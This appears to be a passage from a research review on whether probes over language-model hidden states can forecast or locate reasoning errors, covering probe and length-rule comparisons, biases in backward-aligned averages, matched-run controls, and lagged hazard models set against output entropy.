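Using the probe for picking and retrying tests whether it is useful, but not whether the signal causes errors. Majority voting over the same 12 runs reached 75% for both models, well above the result from the probe's choice.

Replacing hidden states is a more direct test, but its failure is hard to interpret. A state from another run also carries information about that run's text, so inserting it could disrupt the output even if the error signal were causal. The result in the bottom row fits the conclusion least well, because subtracting the direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But these percentages are consistent with as few as 15 runs, which would mean an increase from five correct answers to seven. The experiments therefore give no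 good evidence that the signal causes errors, but they do not rule it out.

A probe reading could forecast an error without causing it, just as a falling barometer can forecast a storm. The reading would have to rise before the error, and none of these interventions measures whether it does.

### Locating the failing step

Subhnil and colleagues test timing more directly by predicting the step at which a run loses recoverability, as defined by rollouts. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two steps of that point. They compare each probe with a rule that multiplies the length of the run by a fixed fraction. The rule does well because runs tend to lose recoverability late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

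At 4B, they trained a probe to identify the failing step from the hidden states of the entire run. The probe also had a side task of classifying the type of failure, and they trained it five times with each of two weights on that task. At 8B, they tested only a probe that predicts the success rate at each step, and they derived the failing step from those predictions.

| Probe | Within two steps: probe | Within two steps: length rule | Trainings in which the probe did better |
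|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 2,289 held-out runs | 46.3% and 45.2% for the two weightings | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, 818 runs with separate reference labels | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, held-out runs | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

On about a third of the runs, either the 4B probe was right and the rule wrong or the reverse, about equally often, so the probe was not simply reproducing the rule. Averaging the five probes trained under one weighting gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points over the rule (interval 0.2 to 5.0), and under the other weighting the gain was 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0). Only the first interval excludes zero, but the two gains are similar. Together they suggest that the hidden states contain a little information about the failing step beyond the length of the run.

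The 4B probe and the length rule both need the finished run, because nobody knows its length in advance, so these results are not forecasts. A monitor would face a harder task because it would have to work before the run ends.

Subhnil and colleagues also examine a probe trained only on whether the final answer was correct. They prove that, with unlimited data, the best such probe outputs the average chance of success given the hidden states so far. Its estimate should therefore fall when the run is no longer recoverable.

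The probe's predicted probability of success was lower at the failing step than at the run's other steps, by 0.035 for the 8B model and 0.021 for the 4B model. Most of this dip reflects the step's position in the run. When the failing step is compared only with steps at a similar relative position in the same run, the dip shrinks to 0.005 for the 8B model (interval 0.004 to 0.006) and 0.002 for the 4B model (interval from a dip of 0.006 to a rise of 0.002). The 4B interval includes the 8B estimate, so the models may not differ. The 4B comparison has 682 runs and the 8B comparison has 7,277.

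Matching on position may hide part of a lasting change, because some matched steps come after the failing one. If the estimate fell and stayed low, those steps would be low too. But the estimate did not usually stay low. The probe still gave a success probability of at least 0.5 at the end of 81% of the 8B runs that had lost recoverability partway.

A prefix may not determine which step will fail, and this could limit a monitor. It does not explain why the 4B probe failed, because that probe read the complete run. Subhnil and colleagues think the main reason is noisy rollout labels. The hidden states also came from slightly too early in the text. All the results concern two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics, and a better probe or better labels might still locate the step.

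Locating the first false statement may be easier. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, argue that a first error appears as a sudden departure from the usual path of the hidden states. These are their results on ProcessBench:

| Method | AUROC for wrong steps | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| Network that reads the whole run | 0.750 | 34.4% |
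| Method that uses the run's own step labels | 0.910 | 68.7% |

The linear probe is better than entropy at recognising wrong steps but much worse at finding the first one. Every step after the first error counts as wrong here, so a probe whose score stays high after the error can get a good AUROC without locating where the error occurred. Entropy's 46.3% accuracy may also be misleading. If it includes error-free solutions, a detector that never raises an alarm gets all of those right.

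The method in the bottom row uses each run's labels to define what normal steps look like in that run, so no monitor could apply it. The network needs no labels but reads the run in both directions. It located 92.9% of first errors on PRM800K, against 68.8% for the linear probe. But when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from about 75% to between 27% and 35%. All these methods average the hidden states over each step, including the tokens that contain the error, so they can detect an error but not forecast it.

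*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and locating errors. Its probes detected whether a chain of reasoning contained an error with 95% accuracy, but located the error with only 74% accuracy.

### Averages taken backwards from the error

An obvious way to look for a warning is to line up all failed runs at their first error and average the probe's readings one step before it, two steps before it and so on. This average can rise towards the error for several reasons, even when the probe gives no warning.

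One is the step's position in the run. If readings rise by 0.02 per step in every run, their average rises by 0.2 over the ten steps before an error, and by the same amount over any other ten steps. The 8B dip that shrank from 0.035 to 0.005 shows how large this effect can be.

The curve also averages over different runs at different points. Suppose half of the failed runs have a constant reading of 2 and make their error at step 5, while the other half have a constant reading of 0 and make theirs at step 25. Six steps before the error, the average is 0 because it includes only the second half, as the first half had not begun. From five steps before the error onwards, the average includes both halves, so the curve jumps to 1 even though no run's reading changed.

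Smoothing can make a probe's reaction to an error appear to come before the error. If readings jump from 0 to 1 when the error appears, a centred average over five steps is already 0.2 two steps earlier and 0.4 one step earlier. The same problem arises in other fields with early warning signals, changes such as rising variance that may precede a sudden shift in a system. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* explains that the shift itself raises the variance, even after the analyst removes gradual trends. In some published studies, researchers did not make sure that they computed the signals only from data before the shift.

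Smoothing only over past readings prevents this, but it does nothing about late labels, which also make a reaction look like a warning.

### Matched runs and shuffled error times

Comparing a failed run with runs that have not yet made an error removes the position effect. For an error at step 30, the analyst takes runs of the same task that are still error-free after step 30 and compares probe scores at the same earlier steps, such as 22, 26, 28 and 29. The difference between the failed run's score and the average of its matches can then show a rise specific to the error. The matches must include runs that make an error later, because excluding them would select runs by their future and make the failed run look unusual too early.

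Without such controls, even a consistent warning can be meaningless. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never shift suddenly. Readings from a language model might likewise rise whenever it approaches a conclusion, right or wrong.

The analyst can also check the result by shuffling the error times in two ways. The first keeps each error's task and step but assigns the error to a random run from the risk set, which includes the run that actually failed. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger, the probe's readings distinguish the failing runs, but perhaps only because those runs had high readings throughout.

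The other way is to keep the run but give it a false error time at a random earlier step. The run's general level stays the same, so a reading that only marks risky runs looks much the same before the false error times as before the real ones. If the reading instead changes shortly before an error, it rises only before the real times. The analyst should still subtract the matched runs' readings at each step, because the false times come earlier in the run.

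Matched runs are easiest to find when tasks have many attempts. With ten attempts per task, perhaps four are still in the risk set when a late error occurs, so their average is noisy. The hazard regression uses the same comparisons more efficiently, but plotting the matched differences can reveal a badly chosen lag or a few runs that dominate the result.

### Does the probe lead the log-probabilities?

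A probe reading that rises before an error is more useful if it also rises before the output probabilities shift. Just before the error, those probabilities are a strong alternative to the probe. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that, of several output statistics, entropy best identifies the first token of an invented passage, but becomes less reliable later in the passage. This entropy is available early enough to forecast an error one token ahead.

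Existing results for hidden states do not show a longer lead. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a risk score computed from hidden states crosses its alarm threshold within 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error, on average. This figure does not show whether the alarm comes before or after the error starts. In the example "The capital of France is Zurich", an alarm at "is" would forecast the error, while an alarm at "Zurich" would detect it.

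To test for a lead, the analyst fits the hazard model at several lags k, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps:

logit h(t) = α(t) + β₀ z(0) + β_k [z(t − k) − z(0)] + γ_k x(t − k).

All four fits should use the same rows, starting at step 9, because otherwise the longer lags would apply to a different set of errors. The output statistics x should include the entropy of the next token and its recent change, as in *HALT*, along with the other stages of the baseline described earlier. These invented coefficients show three possible results:

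| What happens | β at lags 1, 2, 4, 8 | γ at lags 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reading changes before the output does | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Both change just before the error | 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| The probe reading marks risky runs | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |

In the top row, the probe's coefficient β keeps most of its size at lags 2 and 4, where the output statistics' coefficient γ has disappeared. In the bottom row, β is also positive at long lags, but it never fades, which suggests a difference between runs that arose early or noise in the starting reading. A lead requires that β outlast γ and eventually fade.

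If β differs significantly from zero at lag 4 and γ doesn't, that isn't enough to establish a lead, because the two estimates may be close together. It is better to compare the ratio of each coefficient's lag-4 value to its lag-1 value, and to resample whole tasks to get an interval for the difference between the ratios. A ratio is unstable if its coefficient is small at lag 1, so the gain in held-out log-likelihood at each lag is a useful second measure.

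A stricter test keeps the output statistics at lag 1 and increases only the probe's lag. If a probe reading from four steps earlier still improves the forecast, it contains information that the latest output statistics lack. A probe can fail this test and still signal the error earlier than the output statistics do, because those statistics may contain the same information by the last step before the error.

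How useful a lead is depends on how long each step is. A lead of eight tokens is only a few words, which may be enough to stop a model before it writes a false name. A lead of eight agent turns could leave time to run a test or ask a person to check the work.
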